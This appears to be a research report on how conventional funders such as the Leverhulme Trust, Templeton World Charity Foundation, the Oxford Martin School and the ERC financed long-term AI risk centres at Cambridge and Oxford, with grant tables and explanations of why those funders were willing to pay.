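| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | CSER | October 2015 – September 2018 | $2,744,668 | Other Charitable Purposes |
| Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity | Jesus College | August 2017 – July 2019 | $195,421 | Big Questions |
| Global AI Narratives | CFI | December 2018 – July 2021 | $229,960 | Big Questions |
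| A Science of Global Risk | CSER | December 2019 – November 2022 | $1,606,435 | Other Charitable Purposes |

The two grants with AI in their titles total $425,381, less than a tenth of what CSER received. The foundation also gave more than $225,000 to the Berggruen Institute for fellowships on how the work of AI laboratories changes ideas such as creativity and caring. In 2025, it committed nearly $2.8 million to three hubs at Princeton, St Andrews and Macquarie for research on intelligence in humans, other species and machines, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025). At Oxford, whose researchers had been partners in CFI, it is paying $236,995 from May 2026 for a project on AI and virtue, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Generation AI*. These grants concern what minds are and how AI might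 change people, and none has catastrophic risk as its main subject.

### What "Other Charitable Purposes" means

The foundation filed both CSER grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which is not one of its six named areas. It filed the CFI and Jesus College grants under Big Questions even though they also concerned AI, so it probably classified the CSER grants differently because of their aim. CSER proposed to reduce a danger, while Big Questions is for discoveries about human nature and reality. Applicants in at least one part of that programme must explain the theological or philosophical impact of their research. The published summaries of CSER's grants mention no religious purpose, so the centre apparently did not have to present its work in spiritual terms for the money.

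The foundation's other grants suggest that it did not regard the Cambridge grants as minor. The first page of its alphabetical project list, *Explore the projects we've funded*, has ten entries. "A Science of Global Risk" is easily the largest, and the median of the other nine is $330,000. The first CSER grant was more than eight times that median.

The heading also doesn't show whether CSER or the foundation made the first approach, or whether the trustees had to make an exception to their usual priorities. The foundation may have chosen the heading when it built its database, after it had decided to fund the work.

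## Which other conventional funders supported long-term AI research centres?

Two other conventional funders gave more than £1 million to a centre working on long-term AI, and both funded FHI. The Oxford Martin School provided £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research with European Union money, awarded €2 million in 2015. The other grants considered were smaller, were for other work or, at Berkeley, were part of the Leverhulme award under another name.

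### The Oxford Martin School's two grants

James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. It was the largest donation the university had ever received, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. By Sandberg's figures, the School's first grant to FHI, including extensions, totalled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. This averaged about £200,000 a year, roughly 7 per cent of the £3 million a year the endowment was expected to earn. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

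The School also gave FHI a recognised place in the university. FHI's role was to look for long-term questions that cut across the more specific subjects of the School's other institutes. The School's director, Ian Goldin, pressed researchers to show how their work could change anything in practice, and the School was happy to support policy outreach around the world when it could. It was more welcoming of policy work than the Leverhulme Trust, and Sandberg thinks this helped FHI stay ambitious.

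The first grant was not specific to AI, which became a major focus at FHI only after 2009. The second, which FHI won in 2011, was much closer to AI. It provided a further £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through the School's programme on future technology, or about £400,000 a year, twice the earlier rate. A private donor added £225,000. The programme's stated mission was to analyse "long-range technological change and the potential social impacts of future transformative technologies", which describes much of long-term AI research but doesn't mention AI or governance.

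In practice, much of the work was on AI. The programme brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences. FHI also hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom finished *Superintelligence*. The School was FHI's main funder at the time, so it probably paid for at least part of this. When the Leverhulme award came, Goldin called the School an "early supporter" of research on AI's long-term effects (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015), which seems fair.

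The programme's best-known result, however, was about a nearer-term question. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne found a new way to estimate which jobs machines could take over, and concluded that 47 per cent might be at risk. Sandberg calls the figure widely cited and widely misunderstood. Frey and Osborne's research continued in a separate School programme on technology and employment.

Sandberg estimated that the School supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016. That matches the School's share of a total of about £4.2 million, made up of £2.5 million from the School, £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin and £760,000 from private donors. But this total excludes the ERC award and the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Including both, at approximate exchange rates for that year, raises the total to about £6.8 million and lowers the School's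 share to 37 per cent. The share from conventional funders hardly changes, because the ERC is also one. The School and the ERC together account for about 58 per cent of the money awarded, although FHI spent much of the ERC grant after 2016.

Amlin, a commercial reinsurer, fits neither type of funder. Insurers relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could make many of them fail at once. Between 2013 and 2016 it paid FHI to study the question, and the two produced a scoring system for such risks. None of the work was about AI, and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford institute.

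### A European grant about precaution

The ERC gives Advanced Grants to established researchers for projects they design themselves. Bostrom's grant funded UnPrEDICT, a project to find something better than the precautionary principle. Under that principle, people should hold back from a potentially catastrophic technology until scientists have resolved the uncertainty about it.

Bostrom raised two objections to the principle when the university announced the award, in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). First, scientists sometimes cannot resolve the uncertainty without creating a new danger, as a geoengineering experiment might. Second, the principle ignores uncertainty about ethics. For example, how much the present generation owes to future ones can affect a decision more than the remaining scientific doubts.

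According to the objective recorded by CORDIS, the team planned to start with moral uncertainty, using voting theory to combine rival ethical views, and then add methods for dealing with gaps in factual knowledge. One of these gaps is the "anthropic shadow", a bias that can make the worst catastrophes look too unlikely in the historical record because nobody survives to observe them. The team would then apply the framework to geoengineering, to biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and to "automation and machine intelligence", though the objective did not name AI governance.

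CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021, still lists machine intelligence as a case study but replaces geoengineering with information hazards, meaning the harm that can come from spreading true information.

FHI's researchers ended up doing more on governance than the objective would suggest. CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications from the grant, and four of them have AI or superintelligence in their titles. Three of the four are about governance:

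- "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), in which Bostrom asks what would follow if AI developers shared more of their work.
- "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" (2020), in which Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn ask what good policy would look like when people disagree about values.
- "The Windfall Clause" (2020), in which Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to share part of any enormous profits.

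The fourth, Eric Drexler's "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), offers an alternative picture in which advanced AI might develop as a collection of services. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more is arguably a fifth AI paper. Its title doesn't mention AI, but the project's report links the research to paths of AI development.

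The ERC's share of the funding for this work is harder to determine. Authors can credit several funders for one paper, and Dafoe's governance team was growing while Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important source of money. The ERC may have paid for only part of the authors' time. Still, a public research council was supporting work on the governance of superintelligent AI, under a grant it had awarded before CFI existed.

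A title search of the European records for AI grants would also miss the project, because its title doesn't mention AI. CORDIS lists it as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", whereas the announcement in Oxford had "Ethical" instead of "Environmental".

### The smaller donors behind CSER

CSER had also applied to the ERC. Its proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", ranked highly but failed in the final round, according to an early CSER funding update. The title closely resembles that of the second Templeton grant, "A Science of Global Risk", so the Templeton project may have included parts of the rejected plan.

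After the rejection, CSER continued on private gifts. Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, was clearly a field-aligned donor. Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, is harder to classify, because she had previously worked with Cambridge's Development Office and CSER described her support as part of a wider interest in global challenges. Their gifts paid for another year of workshops, communications and grant-writing.

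The ten supporters that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked for funding CSER in 2019–2024 are much more mixed. Four were general-purpose trusts or family foundations: the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment had a narrower purpose, and its money probably went to CSER's environmental research. Three others were field-aligned: the Future of Life Institute Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The last two were an investment firm, Ahren Innovation Capital, and an individual, Luke Ding.

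The Isaac Newton Trust's grant is the best documented of the smaller ones. The Trust distributes money from Trinity College for research and education across the University of Cambridge. It had already given £2.5 million to CRASSH, the humanities centre that later helped prepare the CFI bid. The Trust also knew Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, who had been a trustee while he was Master of Trinity because the Master was then automatically one. He left that post in 2012, years before CSER applied.

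CSER also applied at the right time. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Annual Report* for 2018–19 explains that in 2015 the trustees decided they had built up more unspent income than a charity could justify, and began to offer large "strategic" grants from their reserves. In November 2017 they invited bids of up to £1 million over five years. They received only nine and funded seven, at least in part. By the summer of 2019 the reserves had fallen to the level of the Trust's existing commitments and it was preparing to change its approach, so there might have been little money left if CSER had applied two years later.

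The Isaac Newton Trust's *Annual Report* for 2017–18 records a five-year grant to Price "in partial support of three research associates" at CSER. The grant was at most £750,000, the size of that year's largest strategic grant, which went to clinical medicine. Strategic grants totalled £1.9 million that year, of which about 45 per cent, or some £850,000, went to the arts, humanities and social sciences. CSER apparently shared this portion with a single project on climate justice that was to employ one researcher and a visiting fellow, so a reasonable guess for CSER's grant is around £500,000.

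The Trust did not pay for AI research in particular. Its director wrote of "funding to secure the future of a major research Centre", which almost certainly refers to CSER, and the Trust's list, *Strategic Awards prior to 2019-20*, says only that the money was for postdoctoral fellows. The Trust's general policy was to support early-career researchers and help the university attract matching money from outside. If some of CSER's matching money came from the field-aligned donors CSER lists, the Newton grant, though conventional, helped attract field-aligned money.

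The Blavatnik money is visible mainly in a series of public lectures. Two that CSER had to postpone in 2020 were about sustainable finance and ways of measuring social welfare, not AI, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk four month report*. CSER later depended on a field-aligned funder, the Future of Life Institute, for its most senior post. According to *University of Cambridge*, the institute's page on a $1 million grant, its support paid for a five-year directorship, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023.

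### Present-day AI at CFI

CFI's broader remit attracted two conventional funders interested in the AI of the time. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research on social policy, commissioned a study of the ethics of algorithms, data and AI. In 2019 it published the resulting research roadmap, by Jess Whittlestone and four colleagues. They organised it around conflicts between values, such as between making automated decisions more accurate and treating all groups fairly. Governments have to deal with such conflicts whether or not machines ever reach human-level intelligence.

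Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, later funded Desirable Digitalisation, a joint programme of CFI and the University of Bonn. Its researchers study how to design AI with social justice and environmental sustainability in mind. Both grants supported work in or close to AI governance. They belong in a history of AI ethics funding, but they don't show that conventional funders were willing to pay for research on much more capable systems.

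The two grants make it harder to classify funders by the centre they supported. A list of CFI's funders would include Nuffield and Mercator alongside the Leverhulme Trust, although only Leverhulme had agreed to pay for a programme on AI's long-term effects.

### The Leverhulme money at Berkeley

When Berkeley launched CHAI in August 2016, it named the Leverhulme Trust as a supporter alongside Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The Trust's support was almost certainly Berkeley's share of the CFI award, rather than a second decision to fund long-term AI research.

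The $1.5 million that Russell was to receive was almost certainly part of the CFI grant. Both covered ten years, and the amount is a plausible share for one of three spokes. Eight months before CHAI's launch, the Oxford Martin School had named Berkeley as one of the four universities in the collaboration. Berkeley could not have won such a grant by itself, because only UK universities could lead bids.

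The money should therefore appear once in any total, under CFI. Counting it again under CHAI would add about £1 million that the Trust never gave.

Leverhulme's funding was a small part of CHAI's budget. Its share was $150,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. CHAI received roughly $1 from Leverhulme, the conventional funder, for every $7 from Open Philanthropy, the field-aligned one, so it would be misleading to describe CHAI as another centre founded on conventional money.

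### An endowment for AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon

In November 2016, a month after CFI opened, the law firm K&L Gates gave Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh $10 million to endow work on the ethics of AI and other computing technologies. The gift was to support professors, doctoral students and conferences, and it covered policy as well as ethics. It looks like an American counterpart to the Leverhulme award on size and date alone.

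The gift was an endowment, so it would pay out much less each year than CFI's term grant but would last indefinitely.

The second difference is the subject. K&L Gates was responding to the legal and ethical questions that computing was already raising. A professor with one of the endowed posts could choose to study human-level AI, but the gift's purpose did not call for it, and Carnegie Mellon did not use the money to set up a centre for long-term AI research. At the time, two of the university's research groups held Future of Life Institute grants for technical AI safety, one for checking AI systems that control physical machinery and the other for explaining the behaviour of complex AI. Carnegie Mellon therefore fit the usual pattern, in which the field-aligned funder paid for safety research and the conventional donor paid for ethics.

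The same test would apply to other endowments for AI ethics. A university that raises money for "AI and society" may end up supporting someone who works on long-term questions. But the gift is weak evidence that conventional funders were willing to pay for such work unless the donor or the university made those questions part of the gift's purpose.

### Funders in Sweden and Finland

The ERC was by far the largest conventional funder outside Britain and the United States. On a much smaller scale, a Swedish centre for visiting scholars run by Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg held a guest programme on existential risk in autumn 2017. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers, organised it, and Anders Sandberg of FHI led the scientific side. Visiting researchers worked together in Gothenburg for part of the autumn, and advanced AI was one of several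 dangers on the agenda.

The hosts were universities with a general visitor programme, so this was conventional support. But it created no lasting posts, and many of the visitors already had jobs at places such as FHI. The programme gave an existing network of researchers a place to meet rather than founding a centre.

Another Swedish body, the Global Challenges Foundation, commissioned two reports from CSER in 2019. One mapped the international governance of global catastrophic risk and the other examined what drives such risk, according to *Existential Risk*, a case study the University of Cambridge wrote for a national assessment of research. The foundation exists to reduce global catastrophic risks, so it does not count as a conventional funder.

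Finland's foreign ministry had supported similar work two years earlier, on a report called "Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance". The University of Cambridge credits CSER with inspiring the Finnish government to commission the report, while Sandberg traces it to a workshop that the ministry organised with the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both accounts could be true. The ministry was seeking policy advice on existential risk in general and did not fund a research programme on AI.

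### Clear, partial and false exceptions

In the table, a clear exception is a grant from a conventional funder for work in which advanced AI was a main subject. A partial exception is a grant that supported a centre or programme covering long-term AI but was not specifically for AI. The last column gives the reason each false exception does not count.

Neither of the clear exceptions had AI governance as a stated purpose. The grants that came closest, from Nuffield, Mercator and K&L Gates, were all for work on present-day AI.

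| Verdict | Grant | AI governance in its stated purpose? | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Oxford Martin School to FHI, £1.2 million, 2012–2014 | No, but it covered the social impact of future technologies | Much of the work was on advanced AI |
| Clear | ERC to FHI, €2 million, awarded 2015 | No, but several of the papers are on governance | Machine intelligence was one of three case studies |
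| Partial | Oxford Martin School to FHI, £1.3 million, 2006–2012 | No | AI became a major focus only after 2009 |
| Partial | Isaac Newton Trust to CSER, probably about £500,000, five years | No | General support for three posts |
| Partial | Hauser-Raspe and Blavatnik foundations to CSER, for 2019–2024 | No | General support, including public lectures |
| Partial | Gothenburg guest programme, 2017 | No | A short programme on several existential risks |
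| False | European Union grant to FHI for the ENHANCE project, 2006–2008 | No | About human enhancement |
| False | Amlin to FHI, £0.9 million, 2013–2016 | No | A company's research on insurance |
| False | Grantham Foundation to CSER, for 2019–2024 | No | Probably for environmental research |
| False | Leverhulme Trust to Russell at Berkeley, about $1.5 million over ten years | No | Already part of the CFI award |
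| False | K&L Gates to Carnegie Mellon, $10 million endowment, 2016 | Yes, as ethics and policy | About present-day AI |
| False | Nuffield Foundation to CFI, roadmap published 2019 | Yes, as ethics and social effects | About present-day AI |
| False | Stiftung Mercator to CFI and Bonn | Partly, as the design of fair and sustainable AI | About present-day AI |
| False | Global Challenges Foundation to CSER, two reports, 2019 | Governance of catastrophic risk in general | The funder exists to reduce such risks |
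| False | Finnish foreign ministry, report published 2017 | Governance of existential risk in general | Policy advice for a government |

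## Why were these funders willing when most were not?

Neither the Leverhulme Trust nor the Templeton World Charity Foundation seems to have explained publicly why it funded a Cambridge centre. There are five partial explanations: the Trust's open competition, the applicants' standing, how they described their subject, the attention AI received in 2014 and 2015, and the private donors who paid people to write the bids. Documents establish most of the facts behind these explanations, but the link from those facts to the trustees' decisions is usually an inference.

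### A subject with a poor reputation

In spring 2012 Huw Price told Martin Rees that people regarded some of the issues they wanted CSER to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, because scientists might be leaving serious risks unstudied to protect their reputations. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the founders decided CSER could be a "reputational counterweight". They would lend Cambridge's name, and those of their distinguished supporters, to neglected subjects until it was clear which ones deserved attention.

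AI was one of the harder subjects to make respectable. Price's *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024) describes AI risk in 2011 as a fringe topic with a very small community of researchers. When Price arranged for Jaan Tallinn to lecture at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy in February 2012, some of its staff worried that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. Price himself wrote in a New York Times essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn, though he saw no good grounds for confidence either.

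Price later called the general problem a "reputation trap". Scientists avoid a subject because they would lose standing by taking it seriously, and the people already working on it can't repair their reputations because nobody respectable will look at their evidence. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. He thinks this avoidance is dangerous when wrongly dismissing a warning would do great harm, because the worse a possible outcome is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can responsibly ignore it.

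That is a good argument for looking at AI risk. But Price accepts that most fringe proposals in the history of science were never vindicated, so a trust with one grant to give still needs some reason to choose AI over other unpopular subjects.

Reviewers took the subject seriously. The ERC ranked CSER's proposal highly but rejected it, and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council did the same with another bid. CSER's staff thought the ERC bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because they had asked for a lot of money for work outside the traditional disciplines. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that traditional funders did not easily support such far-reaching work, and that interdisciplinary research was not yet established with them. He was praising his own funder on camera, but the two rejections of highly ranked bids are consistent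 with his account.

### No trustee had to choose AI

The Leverhulme competition had no set topic, so the trustees only had to decide that the Cambridge bid was among the best four they had received. This was a much smaller commitment than deciding that AI risk deserved a programme.

According to Fundermental, Gordon Marshall, the Trust's director, also told academics at Kent in October 2013 that the Trust would be interested in exciting and robust work that research councils would not fund because it was too risky or too interdisciplinary. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a very similar explanation for CSER's difficulties.

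The Trust had already supported philosophers at FHI through its ordinary grants months before it announced the centres competition. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, records that FHI had recently won Leverhulme money for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The grant, which was not for AI, was to pay for Toby Ord, part of Hilary Greaves's time and a new researcher.

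This explanation has two difficulties. First, Marshall also said that the Trust did not want to be the "funder of last resort" for people who had already tried the research councils, and the team behind CFI nearly fit that description. It presumably helped that CFI was a new proposal. Second, the ERC also lets applicants choose their topics, and it had turned CSER down. An open competition let the Trust fund an AI centre without having a policy on AI, but it doesn't explain why this bid beat the others.

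It explains even less about Templeton, which funded CSER outside the list of favoured subjects in its charter. Neither CSER grant is known to have come from an open competition.

### Well-known applicants

The CFI bid had well-known people behind it, including Price, Zoubin Ghahramani and the textbook author Stuart Russell. Rees had helped found CSER, though he was not one of the new centre's named leaders. The university's press release also quoted Stephen Hawking. Price's accounts make clear that CSER's founders meant to use their standing this way.

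It is harder to show that this influenced the Trust. At Kent, Marshall listed "claims of scholarship" among the common failings of unsuccessful applications. He said the Trust had no interest in the H-index (a measure based on citations of a researcher's work), national research assessment scores or any other sign of prestige, and looked only at the project's potential and the applicant's ability to carry it out.

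This is good evidence that a list of honours would not have helped the bid. But an applicant's ability to carry out a project depends partly on reputation, especially when the project is to create a new field. The outside academics who reviewed the proposals would have known who Russell was without seeing his H-index. The first-round guidelines also seem to have asked for an "internationally-recognised" centre, since Fundermental reports that an academic asked whether this meant having international partners.

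The ERC had rejected a centre founded by Price and Rees, so fame alone was not enough. CFI added senior people known for their work in AI. A reviewer who suspected that a philosopher and an astronomer were worrying about science fiction could see that Ghahramani, Russell and Murray Shanahan took the subject seriously. This is probably how standing helped most, though no document confirms it.

The obvious connection to Templeton is the £1 million Templeton Prize, which Rees won in April 2011. It was then the largest annual award to an individual (Banks, 2011, *Martin Rees wins £1m Templeton Prize*). The citation praised his "profound insights" into the cosmos and the questions they raised about humanity's hopes and fears. Rees, who has no religious beliefs, was surprised and told a reporter that he hadn't thought he had the credentials (The Christian Science Monitor, *Templeton Prize surprises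 Cambridge astrophysicist Martin Rees*).

The prize probably did not lead directly to the CSER grants. Rees won it for cosmology, not for his warnings about technology, and before Price had met Tallinn. A separate nine-member committee chose him, and the first CSER grant named Price as director. Still, the award meant that people in the Templeton charities knew one of CSER's founders and were comfortable honouring an atheist. Robert Williams, one of those who had recommended Rees, welcomed it as a sign that the foundation would discuss fundamental questions in "less directly religious language". That would have made an approach from Cambridge easier, but there is no evidence of how it happened.

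### Opportunities as well as dangers

The same small group described its work quite differently to its two main funders, at least in the texts that became public. The press release on CFI refers to the "opportunities and challenges" of AI, "both short and long term". In it, Price says people have barely begun to consider the consequences of machine intelligence, "good or bad". The release does not mention extinction. The closest it comes is Hawking's remark that AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

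The summary of the first Templeton grant, published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, begins with asteroids and nuclear war and ends with the hope of reducing the risk of "our species being wiped out by its own technological success".

Ó hÉigeartaigh also adjusted the emphasis for different readers. When the Future of Life Institute republished the CFI release, he added a preface for readers who already cared about AI risk. He wrote that the new centre's main concern would be making AI safe and beneficial, although it would also study questions beyond the catastrophes that CSER focused on. The ordinary release presented safety mainly as one concern among several.

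The broader remit was substantive. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price compared AI to a self-driving car. He said people want a car to take them safely from A to B, and they want AI to be safe too, but with AI "we don't know where B is". On this view, a centre that studied only accidents would leave out the choice of destination. Several of CFI's early projects had little to do with catastrophe.

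The ERC's decisions are some evidence that framing mattered. It rejected CSER's bid, "A New Science of Existential Risk", but in 2015 funded Nick Bostrom's project on making decisions under uncertainty, which covered some of the same dangers. However, CSER's plan would have cost around £5 million and employed a director and eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, while Bostrom's grant was for €2 million. The panel may have objected more to the cost of CSER's bid than to its title.

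Another weakness is that Cambridge issued the CFI release after the Trust had made its decision, so the bid may have been franker about danger. The best evidence that it wasn't is the Leverhulme Trust's (2016) one-sentence description of the centre, which also left out danger.

The Templeton grant shows that a conventional funder could accept frank talk of extinction. One of the application's five subprojects, on the culture of science, even made the subject's poor reputation a research topic. Price quotes the applicants' argument that science "is not good at casting its net widely", because scientists are under pressure to work within the accepted paradigm. Normally this only delays the recognition of a good idea, but with an extreme risk the delay might be disastrous.

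The argument gave the foundation a reason to act where research councils had not. It may have had special appeal because the foundation uses science to study spiritual questions, another subject many scientists prefer to avoid, though this is a guess. The foundation did pay for the subproject. In 2017 CSER held a workshop on the theme, and the organisers called the speakers on AI risk, nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion their "mavericks".

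### The events of 2014 and 2015

AI's long-term effects became a much more respectable subject while the Cambridge group was applying for money. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015, researchers from companies including Google and DeepMind met policymakers and academics from other disciplines at the Puerto Rico conference, away from journalists. The conference led to an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, calling for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable.

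The Leverhulme reviewers read the Cambridge bid after these events, when they could easily find AI specialists saying in public that the subject needed work. That would have been difficult three years earlier, when Tallinn lectured in Cambridge. The events probably helped the bid, but they did not prompt the competition, which the Trust had announced in December 2014 without any particular subject in mind.

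The applicants had also helped to bring about the change in opinion that created this opportunity. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that CSER co-organised the Puerto Rico conference, and Russell and Hawking were among the scientists drawing attention to the subject.

The dates fit Templeton less well. According to Beckstead, in April 2014 CSER was preparing a £1.5 million application to an unnamed "major foundation". The team expected to submit it in late May and hear the result in November. With the money, CSER planned to hire four postdoctoral researchers for three years, and Price was likely to serve as director. Templeton's first grant also ran for three years under Price and was worth about £1.65 million at the exchange rate Beckstead used, so the application was probably for that grant, or an early version of the successful bid. If so, the team wrote it before *Superintelligence* appeared, and the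 foundation may have decided before the Puerto Rico conference. But the grant did not start until October 2015, which left time for a later decision or a revised bid.

The Oxford Martin School's support for FHI is a clearer counterexample. The School agreed to fund Bostrom's programme on future technology in 2011, when AI risk was still a fringe topic.

### Who paid for the applications

Beckstead, who worked at FHI and warned readers that he might be biased in its favour, recorded CSER's funding in spring 2014. Tallinn had given £60,000, which paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel by senior academics, a little administration, the website and workshops. A further £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and spend 80 per cent of his time on CSER, up from 30 per cent. His top priority there was raising enough money to begin research.

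The £24,000 probably came from Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. CSER says their gifts were partly for fundraising, so donors who already cared about existential risk were paying at least some of the people who wrote the bids to conventional funders.

The first Templeton grant and the Leverhulme award together came to nearly £12 million, about 140 times the £84,000 in early gifts. That ratio is not a rate of return on the gifts, because academics and university staff also gave their time, and CSER received other donations before the Leverhulme award.

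Private gifts could improve a bid's chances more directly. One foundation that usually paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest in CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought seed money and donations might cover the other half for the first year, and this could be the quickest way to launch the centre. Beckstead does not say which foundation it was or whether the plan went ahead.

This explanation is the best documented, at least up to 2014. But Tallinn's money also supported the work on the ERC bid, which failed. The gifts explain why CSER could keep applying after its rejections, when a group of professors with full teaching loads might well have given up.

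The table separates what the documents establish from what has to be inferred.

| Explanation | Leverhulme grant to CFI | Templeton grants to CSER | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Fits well | Does not fit | The rules and Marshall's remarks | That the Trust would not have funded an AI centre otherwise |
| Standing | Fits, mainly through the AI specialists | Fits, perhaps through Rees | The founders' intention to use their reputations | Any effect on reviewers or trustees |
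| Framing | Fits | Does not fit for the first grant | The published wording | That the CFI bid used similar wording |
| Events of 2014–2015 | Fits | Doubtful for the first grant | The dates | That reviewers were influenced |
| Seed money | Fits | Fits | What the gifts paid for up to 2014 | That they still paid for work on the CFI bid in 2015 |

The Leverhulme award is fairly easy to understand on this evidence. The Trust was looking for something new and risky, and a group with time to write offered it a broad proposal backed by AI specialists. Templeton's decision is harder to explain because two of the five explanations do not fit the first grant and a third is doubtful.

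### Why so few funders followed

A funder that waits for applications can support only the subjects people apply to study, and in the early 2010s very few people were in a position to apply. By the end of 2015 CSER's team had lost at least two large bids to public research councils and won two to private foundations. That is a respectable record, but applicants rarely publicise their failures, so the true success rate across the field may have been much lower. Still, the small number of grants does not mean that dozens of funders considered the subject and refused.

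The Leverhulme Trust's rules made a second award of the same kind unlikely. Each university could lead only one bid, so an AI proposal first had to be chosen over every other proposal at its university. Oxford and Imperial could still have led AI bids, but the obvious people to write them had already joined Cambridge's bid. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* shows that the one-bid rule still applies to the round that opens in February 2027.

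The rule against duplication was a greater obstacle. In the first round, the Trust wanted centres with no equivalent anywhere in the world. For the 2018 round, it ruled out duplicating existing work at a comparable scale in any university or council-funded centre, according to the University of Oxford and to Smith, who interviewed Marshall for Research Professional News before the round opened. By then CFI was a large university centre for the long-term effects of AI. Another general centre would have struggled to win funding, though a narrower bid, for example on AI and international law, might have been acceptable.

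These rules applied to only one funder. Elsewhere, the growth of money from funders aligned with the field may have discouraged centres from applying to conventional funders, and those funders from supporting them. A centre that can get millions from Open Philanthropy has less reason to spend months on a bid that a research council may reject in the final round. A conventional funder may prefer subjects without a rich patron. The Leverhulme Trust leaves clinical medicine to the Wellcome Trust for much the same reason. No document shows a funder declining AI work on these grounds, so this is conjecture.

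One might still have expected the Leverhulme award to make the subject safer for other funders. Price describes this happening with cold fusion. Google paid for a research programme in several major laboratories. The results, which its scientists announced in *Nature* in 2019, were mostly negative, but two large European Union grants followed, both citing Google's interest, and an American government agency awarded $10 million to other teams.

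The Leverhulme money had a narrower effect. The Nuffield Foundation and Stiftung Mercator later funded work at CFI, but on present-day AI. Price claims only that Cambridge "may have played some part" in making AI risk a mainstream concern, and thinks the causes would be difficult to separate. The objections continued after the subject became prominent. In 2023, when the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. Price thought this was irresponsible, since the journal could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger.

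## What AI governance research did the two Cambridge centres produce?

CFI and CSER researchers studied the misuse of AI, the idea of an AI race, the limits of ethical principles, ways to check AI companies' claims, and cooperation between China and the West. The centres shared several researchers, who often wrote with colleagues at Oxford or at the AI company OpenAI, so few of the best-known works belong to one centre alone. Much of this research was about AI systems that already existed or seemed likely to exist soon.

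### CFI's projects

Early on, Price counted ten CFI projects. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher and involved more than one institution. Price called them the "root structure" of a new research community because they also drew in people from other fields.

Leverhulme CFI's *Completed Projects* also has ten entries, but two share a description and are probably one project under two names. The table sorts the resulting nine projects and adds the centre's other main lines of work. The classification is a judgement based on the descriptions.

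| Project or programme | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and Responsible Innovation | How technologists and policymakers can work together on responsible AI | Governance |
| Autonomous Weapons – Prospects for Regulation | Whether and how to regulate such weapons | Governance |
| Politics and Democracy | Accountability and representation as AI advances | Governance |
| Horizon-Scanning and Road-Mapping | Possible breakthroughs and their social effects | Partly governance |
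| AI: Futures and Responsibility (with CSER) | Extreme or long-lasting effects of AI, and policies to shape them | Governance |
| The Value Alignment Problem | Designing AI that doesn't act against human values by accident | Technical |
| Fair and interpretable machine learning | Systems whose decisions people can understand | Technical |
| Kinds of Intelligence | How human, animal and machine minds differ | Philosophical |
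| Agents and Persons | Whether AI could be an agent or a person | Philosophical |
| Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence | Hidden value judgements in the science of intelligence | Philosophical |
| Augmented Intelligence | How digital technology changes human thinking | Philosophical |
| The Ethics of Augmentation | The ethics of enhancing human intelligence | Philosophical |
| AI narratives | Stories people tell about AI | Cultural |
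| Desirable Digitalisation (with Bonn) | Social justice and sustainability in AI design | Cultural, partly governance |

Three or four of the nine completed projects were on governance, depending on whether horizon-scanning counts. CFI said it pursued the weapons project because military demand gives developers a strong incentive to build high-level AI, so an agreement to limit such weapons might also affect how more advanced systems develop. The policy project started from the open letter that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and its researchers hoped to encourage a "safety and benefits" culture in industry. The democracy project was about what kind of politics could control AI and what kind AI might produce.

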